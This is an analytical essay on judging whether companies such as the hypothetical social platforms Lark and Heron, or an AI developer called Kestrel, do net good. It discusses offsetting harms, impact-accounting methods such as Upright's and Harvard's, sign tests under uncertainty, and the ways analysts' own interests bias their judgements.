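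Heath's approach gives a more definite answer about Lark, but it may permit too much elsewhere. Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, imagine a grower of red apples who loses her only income and starves after shoppers switch to a rival's blue ones. The market has worked perfectly, so nobody has done wrong under Heath's rules. A newspaper that loses its advertisers to a better platform is a milder example. Heath replies that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh such harms, which is reasonable when laid-off reporters can find other work, but not when they would go hungry.

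Endörfer and Larue also think that managers rarely know enough to tell which deals are efficient. They suggest that companies should make mutually beneficial deals without discriminating or exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. A manager can apply this rule without calculating the company's net effect. If a company's own research shows that many teenagers use its app late at night, the company can't easily claim that it couldn't have foreseen their lost sleep.

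A contractor might have complaints that efficiency and foreseeable harm don't cover. *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* discusses Abraham Singer's objection that Heath gives managers no duty to reduce inequality. Singer would add such a duty, which could matter more to low-paid moderators than to engineers with several job offers.

Employees may also have duties to outsiders. According to Mejia and Mass, Heath's 2023 book *Ethics for Capitalists* extends his approach from managers to everyone in a capitalist economy. An engineer who designs notifications sent to children at night would then share responsibility for any harm they cause, as well as receiving a salary.

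None of these theories implies that an engineer's $39,000 is worth more than anyone else's. Managers owe their staff things they don't owe strangers, such as the pay they promised, a safe workplace and fair warning of layoffs. An impartial judge of the company should count what these things are worth to the staff, but the managers' special duty to their staff is not a reason to count the staff's welfare twice.

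A father may buy his daughter a piano instead of giving the money to a stranger's child, but he may not steal the neighbours' piano for her. Heron may likewise spend $10 million of legitimate profit on childcare for its staff instead of a charity for non-users. But if the same $10 million would stop its products from making non-users ill, it should fix the products first. The company may favour its own people when choosing whom to help, but that doesn't entitle it to harm anyone else.

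### Whether good works can make up for harm

The economists Matthew Kotchen and Jon Moon found that when companies do more harm, they also do more good. They studied ratings of nearly 3,000 publicly traded companies from 1991 to 2005. Each company had one score for responsible conduct, such as charitable giving and profit-sharing, and another for irresponsible conduct, such as pollution, unsafe products and very high executive pay. When a company's score for irresponsible conduct rose by one unit, its score for responsible conduct was about 0.1 units higher the next year.

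Companies' good deeds often benefited people other than those they harmed. Worse environmental conduct predicted better treatment of employees (0.126 units) about as strongly as it predicted improvements in that conduct (0.122 units). Companies with governance problems, such as excessive executive pay, tended to do more for staff and local communities without improving their governance.

Kotchen and Moon interpret this as companies trying to make up for their bad conduct, which is plausible because the effect was stronger in industries under more public scrutiny. But the ratings record what companies did, not how much anyone's life improved or worsened, so they can't show whether the good works were large enough to make up for the bad conduct.

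Johnson and Ahn (2019) ran nine studies of how people judge someone who has done both good and bad. In participants' judgements, good acts only partly made up for bad ones, and the size of the good act made little difference. A company that cares mainly about its reputation could therefore prefer a small, visible donation to an expensive one. Judgements also depended on whether the good act helped the people who had been harmed.

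The philosophical debate is largely about that last point. Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when a second action that reduces a risk can make it permissible to have imposed that risk. In their main example, Meg's motorboat releases a toxin into a river, but she also runs a machine that removes the same amount. Nobody downstream is more likely to be harmed than if she had stayed at home, so Barry and Cullity think she has imposed no risk.

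Her neighbour Greg releases the same toxin but runs his machine in a different river. He has made one town safer and another more dangerous, and it is hard to see how he could justify this to the second town. Heron's generosity to its engineers is like Greg's machine, because it does nothing for the people Heron harms.

Much of that generosity isn't a good work, because Heron already owes it to its employees. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* restates another of their cases, in which a town pays a man to remove 100 units of toxin from its river. He does so, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. He can't claim credit for the removal, because he already owed it to the town. Heron likewise can't claim credit for paying its engineers the salaries in their contracts, because they have done the work. Only benefits beyond what Heron owes could count as an offset.

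John and colleagues distinguish four kinds of offset. The table applies them to a teenager whom Lark's feed might make ill.

| Kind of offset | Example | Does it make Lark's conduct permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the harm | Lark blocks a harmful notification before it reaches her | It may |
| Compensating the victim | Lark pays for her treatment | No |
| Preventing similar harm to others | Lark funds a clinic for other teenagers | No |
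| Doing a different kind of good for others | Lark gives its engineers free childcare | No |

To defend the last two rows, they imagine an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire-safety work that saves at least six people elsewhere. Almost nobody thinks the donation makes the fire permissible. But if helping different people can make up for a minor wrong, it can presumably also make up for one that is very slightly worse. Repeating this step many times leads to the conclusion that the donation makes up for the arson. Anyone who accepts offsetting for minor wrongs but not for arson has to explain why it fails at some exact point in between.

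This is a strong argument against a general right to offset harm, but a defender could say that the boundary is vague, like the one between a hill and a mountain. Some philosophers defend offsetting. A speaker at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* argued in 2022 that minimising all the harm we do would take over our lives, and that good done on other occasions can make some harm permissible. That reasoning is much less persuasive for a company, which has no personal life to protect. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) replies to Elson, a philosopher who thinks that moving harm from some people to others is no injustice if the total doesn't rise. On Elson's view, Greg has done nothing unjust.

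The hardest cases involve risks to a single group. Suppose Lark's feed raises every teenage user's chance of depression by 1 in 10,000, and Lark pays for counselling that lowers each user's chance by the same amount. This may change which teenagers become depressed, but it doesn't raise anyone's overall chance of depression. Barry and Cullity compare this kind of offset to shaking the bag before a lottery that will decide who suffers a harm, which probably changes who loses but not anyone's chance of losing.

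John and colleagues answer with the example of a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which returns everyone's chance of death to what it was before she fired. She has still acted terribly. But her case may seem so much worse than Lark's because she was trying to kill people, while Lark is not trying to make anyone depressed.

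Counselling of this kind is therefore the best offset a company could offer, but it has to help the same people at the right time. If it starts three years later, it protects younger teenagers but leaves the original group at greater risk, which puts Lark in Greg's position.

A company might instead claim credit for keeping out a worse rival. Barry and Cullity imagine a man who pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a polluting boat trip and then takes an equally polluting trip himself. The river is no dirtier than if Ned had gone, but they think the man still acts wrongly. They compare the outcome with what would have happened if neither man had gone boating, so he gets no credit for preventing Ned's wrong.

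The same reasoning applies to Lark. Keeping out a worse rival improves Lark's net effect, but it doesn't entitle Lark to harm a teenager, even if the rival would have done worse. Judging whether society is better off can therefore require a different baseline from judging whether a company acted permissibly.

Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity go too far. Suppose the man could spend $100 either on removing his own pollution or on paying Ned to stay at home. If he is allowed to go boating when he removes his own pollution, Berkey doubts that people downstream have much more to complain about when he pays Ned instead. This argument would help only a company that could have made its own product safe for about the same price.

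The circumstances of the people at risk may matter too. Berkey argues in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* that doing more good elsewhere can take priority over offsetting a risk when the people exposed to it are unjustly well off. If Heron's products mainly annoyed rich people, the company might do better to spend money on poor contractors than on offsetting that annoyance. This argument doesn't help justify benefits to engineers who earn $300,000 a year.

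A company could try to avoid these difficulties by giving its profits to an extremely effective charity. Suppose Lark's owners donated the $55 million they gain from the night notifications. Teenagers lose $350 million, while employees and other users gain $65 million, so each donated dollar would have to do more than $5 of good to bring the total above zero. A very good charity might manage that. But Barry and Cullity argue that someone who could have removed a serious risk generally can't justify imposing it by spending the money on a better cause instead. Lark can stop notifying teenagers at night, and its owners can still give to charity out of the other $95 million.

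## Whether a large platform can be given a single verdict

Lark should stop its night notifications whether or not society is better off with Lark. Whether society is better off is a much harder question, and some people doubt that anyone could answer it for a platform the size of Facebook. There are four main arguments for this doubt, and each has a reply.

### Effects on a whole society

The experiments that paid people to leave Facebook could not detect its effects on the whole country, because all the participants still lived in a country that had it. If Facebook made politics angrier and this cost every adult $100 a year, those who left and those who stayed would both lose the $100, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the loss.

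Researchers can sometimes compare whole communities instead. Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time from 2004, so in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare colleges that had just got it with colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This figure includes harm to students who never joined, but it excludes anything that affected every college at once. The Facebook of 2005 was also a much simpler product than Instagram is now.

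Comparisons over time and between countries cover more, but make it harder to identify causes. Fortune (2023) describes an Oxford study that found only small and inconsistent changes in wellbeing and mental health over two decades in which the internet and mobile broadband spread worldwide. This makes a huge harm to everyone less likely. But the study covers the internet as a whole, so the benefit of cheap calls to relatives could offset the damage from a video feed. Its averages could also hide serious harm to a small group.

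Asking people about a world without the platform makes the right comparison. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* cites a Harris poll in which majorities of parents, thinking about their own children, wished the major platforms had never been invented. But parents haven't seen that world, so their answers are partly guesses. Researchers can estimate society-wide effects only roughly.

### Goods without a common measure

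Suppose a platform raises the average citizen's income by $200 a year and also makes it easier for the government to track its critics. Adding up these effects requires a dollar value for political freedom, which may not have one.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. A citizen might think hard about the country with the platform and the country without it, and still be unable to rank them. If the two were equally good, an extra dollar of income would make the country with the platform better. But if the extra dollar doesn't help her decide, they don't seem to be equal. She may just be unsure which is better, but Raz would say that in some cases there is nothing further to find out.

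The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that very different things can still be compared when one is much better than the other. It is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible painter. So the difference between music and painting can't be what makes the first comparison hard. Similarly, a platform that gave each citizen a dollar a year and kept a dictator in power would plainly be bad for the country.

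An analyst can therefore use a range of prices. If reasonable citizens would each value the lost freedom at anything from $50 to $500 a year, a platform that provides each of them with a yearly gain of $20 does net harm, and one that provides $1,000 does net good, but a gain of $200 leaves the question open. Incommensurability thus prevents a verdict on some platforms but not on others.

### Effects nobody can foresee

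In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose descendants, two thousand years later, is Adolf Hitler. Almost any act can change who meets whom and which children are born, and what those children do has effects for centuries. The effects we can see may be a tiny part of the total. Facebook must have changed when and with whom millions of people had children, and no one can know whether their descendants will include more tyrants or more inventors of vaccines.

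This argument applies to a bakery as much as to Facebook, so if it ruled out a verdict on Facebook, it would rule out nearly every judgement about what does good. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives a reason to ignore many of these effects. We have no more reason to expect a chance meeting to produce a tyrant than to prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected result.

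Greaves thinks other cases are harder, because we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Facebook helps protesters to organise, and it also helps the police to find them. We can't assume these effects cancel out, because nothing suggests they are the same size.

Her reply therefore addresses chance meetings but not politics. An analyst can still estimate Facebook's net effect up to, say, 2040 and state that the later effects are unknown. Few practical decisions depend on a verdict about everything Facebook will ever cause.

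### One name for many activities

A single total can hide large differences between a company's products, as it did with Lark's messaging app and video feed. Jobs within a company differ too. In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Vardi asks whether it is ethical to work for large technology companies. A reader who had spent 17 years at Google before moving to Meta replied that outsiders wrongly treat these companies as monocultures. He had found jobs there that directly involved keeping users safe or obeying the law.

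But some decisions concern a whole company. An investor, for example, can't buy shares in Google Maps alone. For such decisions, Allcott, Montanari and colleagues (2023), in *An Economic View of Corporate Social Impact*, define a company's impact as the welfare society would lose if the company left the market. They surveyed 3,500 people and estimated the impact of 74 large firms. Among other things, they asked customers whether they would still buy from a firm that raised its prices by 25%, and workers whether they would look for another job if their pay fell by 10%. When few people would leave, the product or job must be worth much more to them than the alternatives.

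Walmart's grocery business came out best, at +$151 billion a year, and the cigarette maker Philip Morris worst, at −$17 billion. Customers' gains were far larger than those of workers or owners, as they probably are at Meta. But Allcott and colleagues treat each firm as if it made one representative product, so their method can't show whether one product's benefits offset another's harm. They included smartphones but no social networks, and asking about a 25% price rise would make no sense for a free app.

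Even a company with one product can have more than one figure for its impact. Suppose two identical messaging apps are together worth $1 billion a year to their users, and either could serve everyone. If one closed, users would lose nothing, so each has an impact of zero. If both closed, users would lose the whole $1 billion. Allcott and colleagues therefore also divide an industry's total impact among its firms, by averaging the loss from each firm's departure over every order in which the firms could leave. This method credits each app with $500 million. Zero is the right figure for a regulator thinking of closing one app, while $500 million is more useful to an investor deciding whether to avoid the industry.

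### Upright's net impact model

Despite these difficulties, some organisations publish overall assessments of companies. One is the Upright Project, a technology company in Helsinki. Its document *The Upright Methodology* lists 19 categories of impact in four areas.

| Area | Categories |
|---|---|
| Society | Jobs, taxes, societal infrastructure, equality, societal stability |
| Knowledge | Knowledge infrastructure, creating knowledge, distributing knowledge, scarce human capital |
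| Health | Diseases, physical activity, diet, relationships, meaning and joy |
| Environment | Greenhouse gases, other emissions, fresh water, biodiversity, waste |

Upright starts by listing a company's products and their main effects. Its software then searches scientific articles for evidence about those effects, as CFA Institute's *The Upright Project and the Quest for Net Impact* (2019) explains. The database held 130 million articles at the time and has since grown to more than 200 million. According to Sustainable Brands, Upright estimates the costs and benefits of the whole private sector and then assigns each company a share of them. Upright's analysts set the questions and check that the results make sense.

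A category can contain both good and bad effects. CFA Institute's *Measuring Corporate Impact*, for example, lists both positive and negative entries for Siemens under physical disease. Upright doesn't depend on what companies choose to report, so it can cover far more of them than any team of economists could study. Radboud University's *Library Guide Business Administration & Economics* puts the number of company profiles at about 57,000.

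Upright is right to focus on products. Maria 01, a start-up campus in Helsinki, used Upright's model on its member companies and reported that most of a company's impact typically comes from customers using what it sells. Jobs, taxes and skilled labour were still significant for these start-ups because they had little revenue. Their share of the impact should be much smaller for a platform with billions of users.

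Upright counts jobs as a benefit but counts "scarce human capital", which it also measures in "nerd years", as a resource the company uses up. The two entries are consistent, because an engineer gains an income while other possible employers, such as a hospital, lose her labour.

Whether hiring her counts as good overall then depends on the values assigned to her job and her scarce skills. If her job counts as a $100,000 benefit and the use of her skills as a $150,000 cost, hiring her makes the company look $50,000 worse. Reversing the values makes it look $50,000 better. Scientific articles can show that lost sleep makes depression more likely, but they can't settle which values are right, or how many cases of depression are as bad as a million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

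Giving each company a share of an industry's total also means choosing how to divide it, and that choice is easy to miss. Suppose video feeds do $2 billion of harm to teenagers in total, and Lark has a quarter of the industry's revenue. Dividing the harm in proportion to revenue would assign Lark $500 million, even if its feed does $700 million of harm. The Upright Project says it assesses companies by what they produce, not by how they run themselves. Its profile of Lark might therefore be the same whether or not Lark sent the night notifications or lied to parents about them.

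The Upright Project advises readers to look at the shape of a profile, meaning the relative size of a company's different impacts. This is better than relying on one number, but saying that a company's harm to health is larger than its contribution to knowledge still requires measuring both on the same scale.

### Harvard's product accounts

The Harvard project that produced the employment accounts also tried to value products in money. Serafeim and Trinh (2020), in *A Framework for Product Impact-Weighted Accounts*, describe seven elements:

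- Quantity is how many people the product reaches.
- Duration is how long they can use it.
- Access covers its price and whether it reaches people whom other companies neglect.
- Quality covers safety, effectiveness and whether the product meets a basic need.
- Optionality is whether customers can choose freely, with full information and real alternatives.
- Environmental use covers pollution and efficiency while people use the product.
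- End of life covers how much of it they can recycle.

How freely people choose to use a product matters most for a social network, because addiction and hidden risks both make that choice less free. Access can be misleading, since a free app looks very affordable even though its users give up their attention to use it. Even for ordinary products, most of what customers save through a lower price is money transferred from the owners.

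The accounts also need a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can reverse the result. Suppose the average teenager who uses Lark's feed loses 40 minutes of sleep a night, while users of the average feed lose 50 minutes and users of the best one lose 20.

| Benchmark | Lark's effect on each teenager's sleep |
|---|---|
| Absolute: no feed at all | 40 minutes lost |
| Relative: the average feed | 10 minutes gained |
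| Relative: the best feed | 20 minutes lost |

*Impact Accounting for Product Use* (Serafeim and Trinh, 2021) treats the choice between relative and absolute benchmarks as part of designing such accounts. *Monetary Impact Accounts* (Zochowski and Daulton, 2023) explains that the project favoured comparing products with the best in class, so that a product would not look good merely because its industry was bad. A relative benchmark is useful to an engineer redesigning the feed or an investor choosing between two feeds, but it can't show whether society would be better off without feeds. The Impact Economy Foundation's *Principles of the Impact-Weighted Accounts Framework* sensibly requires analysts to describe the reference they used.

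The project also counted only the direct effects of using a product. Zochowski and Daulton admit that this leaves out wider effects but think it probably reduces errors. For a social network, it would probably leave out the teacher whose students come to class tired and the newspaper that loses its advertisers. Treating such an account as the company's net effect means, in practice, that these people's interests don't count.

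The project applied its method to more than 50 companies in seven sectors, none of them social networks. Food and oil companies mostly had negative results, and telecommunications companies mostly had positive ones. The project reported each result as a percentage of the company's earnings before items such as interest and tax. This allows comparisons between companies of different sizes, but it makes the result depend on profit. A $100 million harm is 10% of earnings for a company that earns $1 billion and 100% for one that earns $100 million, even though the harm to the victims is the same.

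### Conclusions that don't need a total

Some guides for investors reject totals of this kind. *Leveraging Integrated Return Model for Investors Decision making* forbids readers to offset a company's financial, social and environmental results against each other. Future-Fit Business, which publishes a standard for companies, says no single rule can settle whether a trade-off is acceptable. Listing the results separately is a good start, but a regulator who has to allow or forbid a product will end up weighing them anyway, and it is better to do so openly.

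One way is to give a range for each entry. The table gives these ranges for Heron in billions of dollars a year, relative to a world without Heron's products.

| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 staff | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| Owners | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| 300 million non-users, −$30 or −$10 each | −9.0 | −3.0 |
| 200 million users, −$10 or +$20 each | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Total | −8.0 | +9.5 |

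The true total is unlikely to be at either end, because that would require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. But even a much narrower range would include zero, so the evidence doesn't show whether Heron does more good than harm. The same is true if the staff are left out, which gives a range of −$9 billion to +$5 billion.

A sign test shows whether a result stays positive, or stays negative, under every reasonable assumption. Lark's night notifications bring employees, owners and users $120 million a year and do $350 million of harm to teenagers. If the benefits could be anywhere from $80 million to $180 million, and the harm anywhere from $200 million to $500 million, the net effect is between −$420 million and −$20 million. The notifications pass the test because the net effect is negative across the whole range.

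The notifications are easier to judge than the company because most of Lark's effects are the same with or without them. If nobody knew whether the messaging app was worth $300 million or $900 million, Lark's total would be very uncertain, but the comparison between Lark with and without notifications would not change.

Allcott and colleagues find that cigarette companies make society worse off under mainstream estimates of the harm from smoking. They find that the average oil company has a positive impact, but that the impact becomes negative if the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide is twice the official American figure. Someone who thinks the true cost might be twice that figure should not call the average oil company good for society.

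An analyst can easily abuse a sign test by choosing a narrow range and calling everything outside it unreasonable. Reporting the point at which the answer would change helps guard against this. For the notifications, the answer would change if the harm were about a third of the estimate.

*Managing Social Impact* proposes judging a single initiative by whether it met its goals, what else it changed and how it compares with the alternatives. Meta's new two-hour limit for teenagers is well suited to this approach. Without reaching a verdict on Meta as a whole, researchers could find out whether teenagers slept more, how many moved to another app, and whether silencing notifications alone would have done as much.

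### When one risk dominates

For a company that develops advanced AI, one possible effect may outweigh all the others. Suppose a developer called Kestrel has 5,000 employees who each gain $100,000 a year, or $0.5 billion in total. Each year its owners gain $5 billion and its users $100 billion, while fraud, lost jobs and other ordinary harms cost outsiders $20 billion. The net benefit is $85.5 billion a year.

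Suppose Kestrel's systems also have a small chance of causing a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive. If each death counts as a loss of only $1 million, far below the value American regulators use, the catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion. An annual chance of about 1 in 94,000 would cancel Kestrel's other net benefits. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $800 billion, more than nine times those benefits. The expected loss would be larger if it also counted people who would never be born.

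The employees' gains have little effect on this result. If they gained nothing, the chance at which Kestrel's total reaches zero would fall from about 1 in 93,600 to about 1 in 94,100.

Nobody knows the real chance. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These figures are for all AI over the long run. If Kestrel were responsible for a hundredth of a 5% risk, spread evenly over fifty years, its share would be 1 in 100,000 a year and its total would be +$5.5 billion. With a 10% risk, the total would be −$74.5 billion. Both risk estimates are common among experts, and the hundredth and the fifty years are guesses.

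It isn't even clear whether this entry is a benefit or a harm. Kestrel may be lowering the risk if a more reckless developer would otherwise take its place. But its success may also make its rivals hurry, which could add more risk than its own systems do. Its products might also help prevent another catastrophe, such as a pandemic. Greaves finds this kind of case hard because there are specific reasons on each side and no good way to weigh them.

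Leaving out the catastrophe counts its risk as zero. The odds are large enough for governments to care about. The US nuclear regulator has used a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core, a far smaller disaster than the one Kestrel might cause.

A sign test works better on Kestrel's precautions than on Kestrel itself. If extra safety testing costs $100 million a year, it is worth the money if it lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 80 million. Even an optimist who puts the total annual risk at one in a million should support the testing if it would remove 2% of that risk. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree about the testing even if they disagree about whether Kestrel should exist.

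### The judge's own interest

All these methods leave room for judgement, and people tend to judge in their own favour. Babcock and Loewenstein describe several experiments on this in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of students negotiated over a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both read the same documents, and each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy.

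When students knew which side they were on before reading the documents, those playing the motorcyclist guessed that the judge would award about $18,600 more than those playing the driver did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Knowing their side seems to have affected how they understood the evidence, even though they were paid for accurate guesses.

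The same bias can affect the choice of baseline. Babcock and Loewenstein also report on teachers' pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where union leaders and school boards each listed the districts they considered comparable to their own. Average pay was about $700 a year higher in the districts the unions chose than in those the boards chose.

An engineer who reads a study of teenagers' sleep after accepting a job at Heron is in a similar position to the students who knew their side first, and so is a lawyer whose fee depends on proving that Heron caused the lost sleep. Warning people about the bias did little to reduce it, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case closed most of the gap. Analysts could make the same kind of list, and settle the baseline and the ranges before seeing the results.

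Vardi, a computer scientist, suspects that pay has this effect on technology workers. He quotes the writer Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Interests can also affect which questions people ask. Bulger (2022), in *Moving Fintech Closer to Impact*, reasonably complains that common company ratings leave out what the companies' products do. Her client was the payments company PayPal, and she recommends measuring product impact partly because it would help PayPal stand out from its competitors. A company is more likely to commission a study if it expects to look good, though that doesn't make Bulger wrong.

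Interests also affect whose case the public hears. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a law would end Heron's harm to non-users but also wipe out the gains of its staff and owners, and a campaign for or against it costs $50 million. If every non-user gave 17 cents, they could fund a campaign for the law, which would save each of them $20. But one person's 17 cents would not change the outcome, and she would benefit from the law whether or not she paid, so she has little reason to contribute.

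Heron's 50,000 employees are also tempted to let others pay for a campaign, but a founder who receives a tenth of the owners' $3 billion a year has $300 million at stake and would gladly fund the whole campaign himself. The public may therefore hear far more about Heron's benefits than its harms, even if the harms are larger. State governments can partly correct this by suing on behalf of people who would never organise, as they did with Meta.

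Some employees do speak against their own interest. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, worked on the problem of political manipulation of the platform. Hendrix (2021) reports in *Is It Ethical To Work At Facebook?* that when she left, she wrote to colleagues, "I know that I have blood on my hands now". She turned down about $64,000 in severance pay because accepting it would have meant agreeing not to criticise the company. Hendrix quotes another employee who had joined hoping to improve society and was struggling to reconcile the job with their values.

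Zhang's sacrifice is a good reason to believe that she was sincere, and her work is a good reason to trust her about the manipulation she saw, but neither makes her an authority on Facebook's value to a grandmother with relatives abroad. The employees whose words reach reporters are also unlikely to be typical, since contented employees have little reason to leak. One activist told Hendrix that people inside Facebook had probably saved lives, and any who did may know as little about political manipulation as Zhang did about their work.
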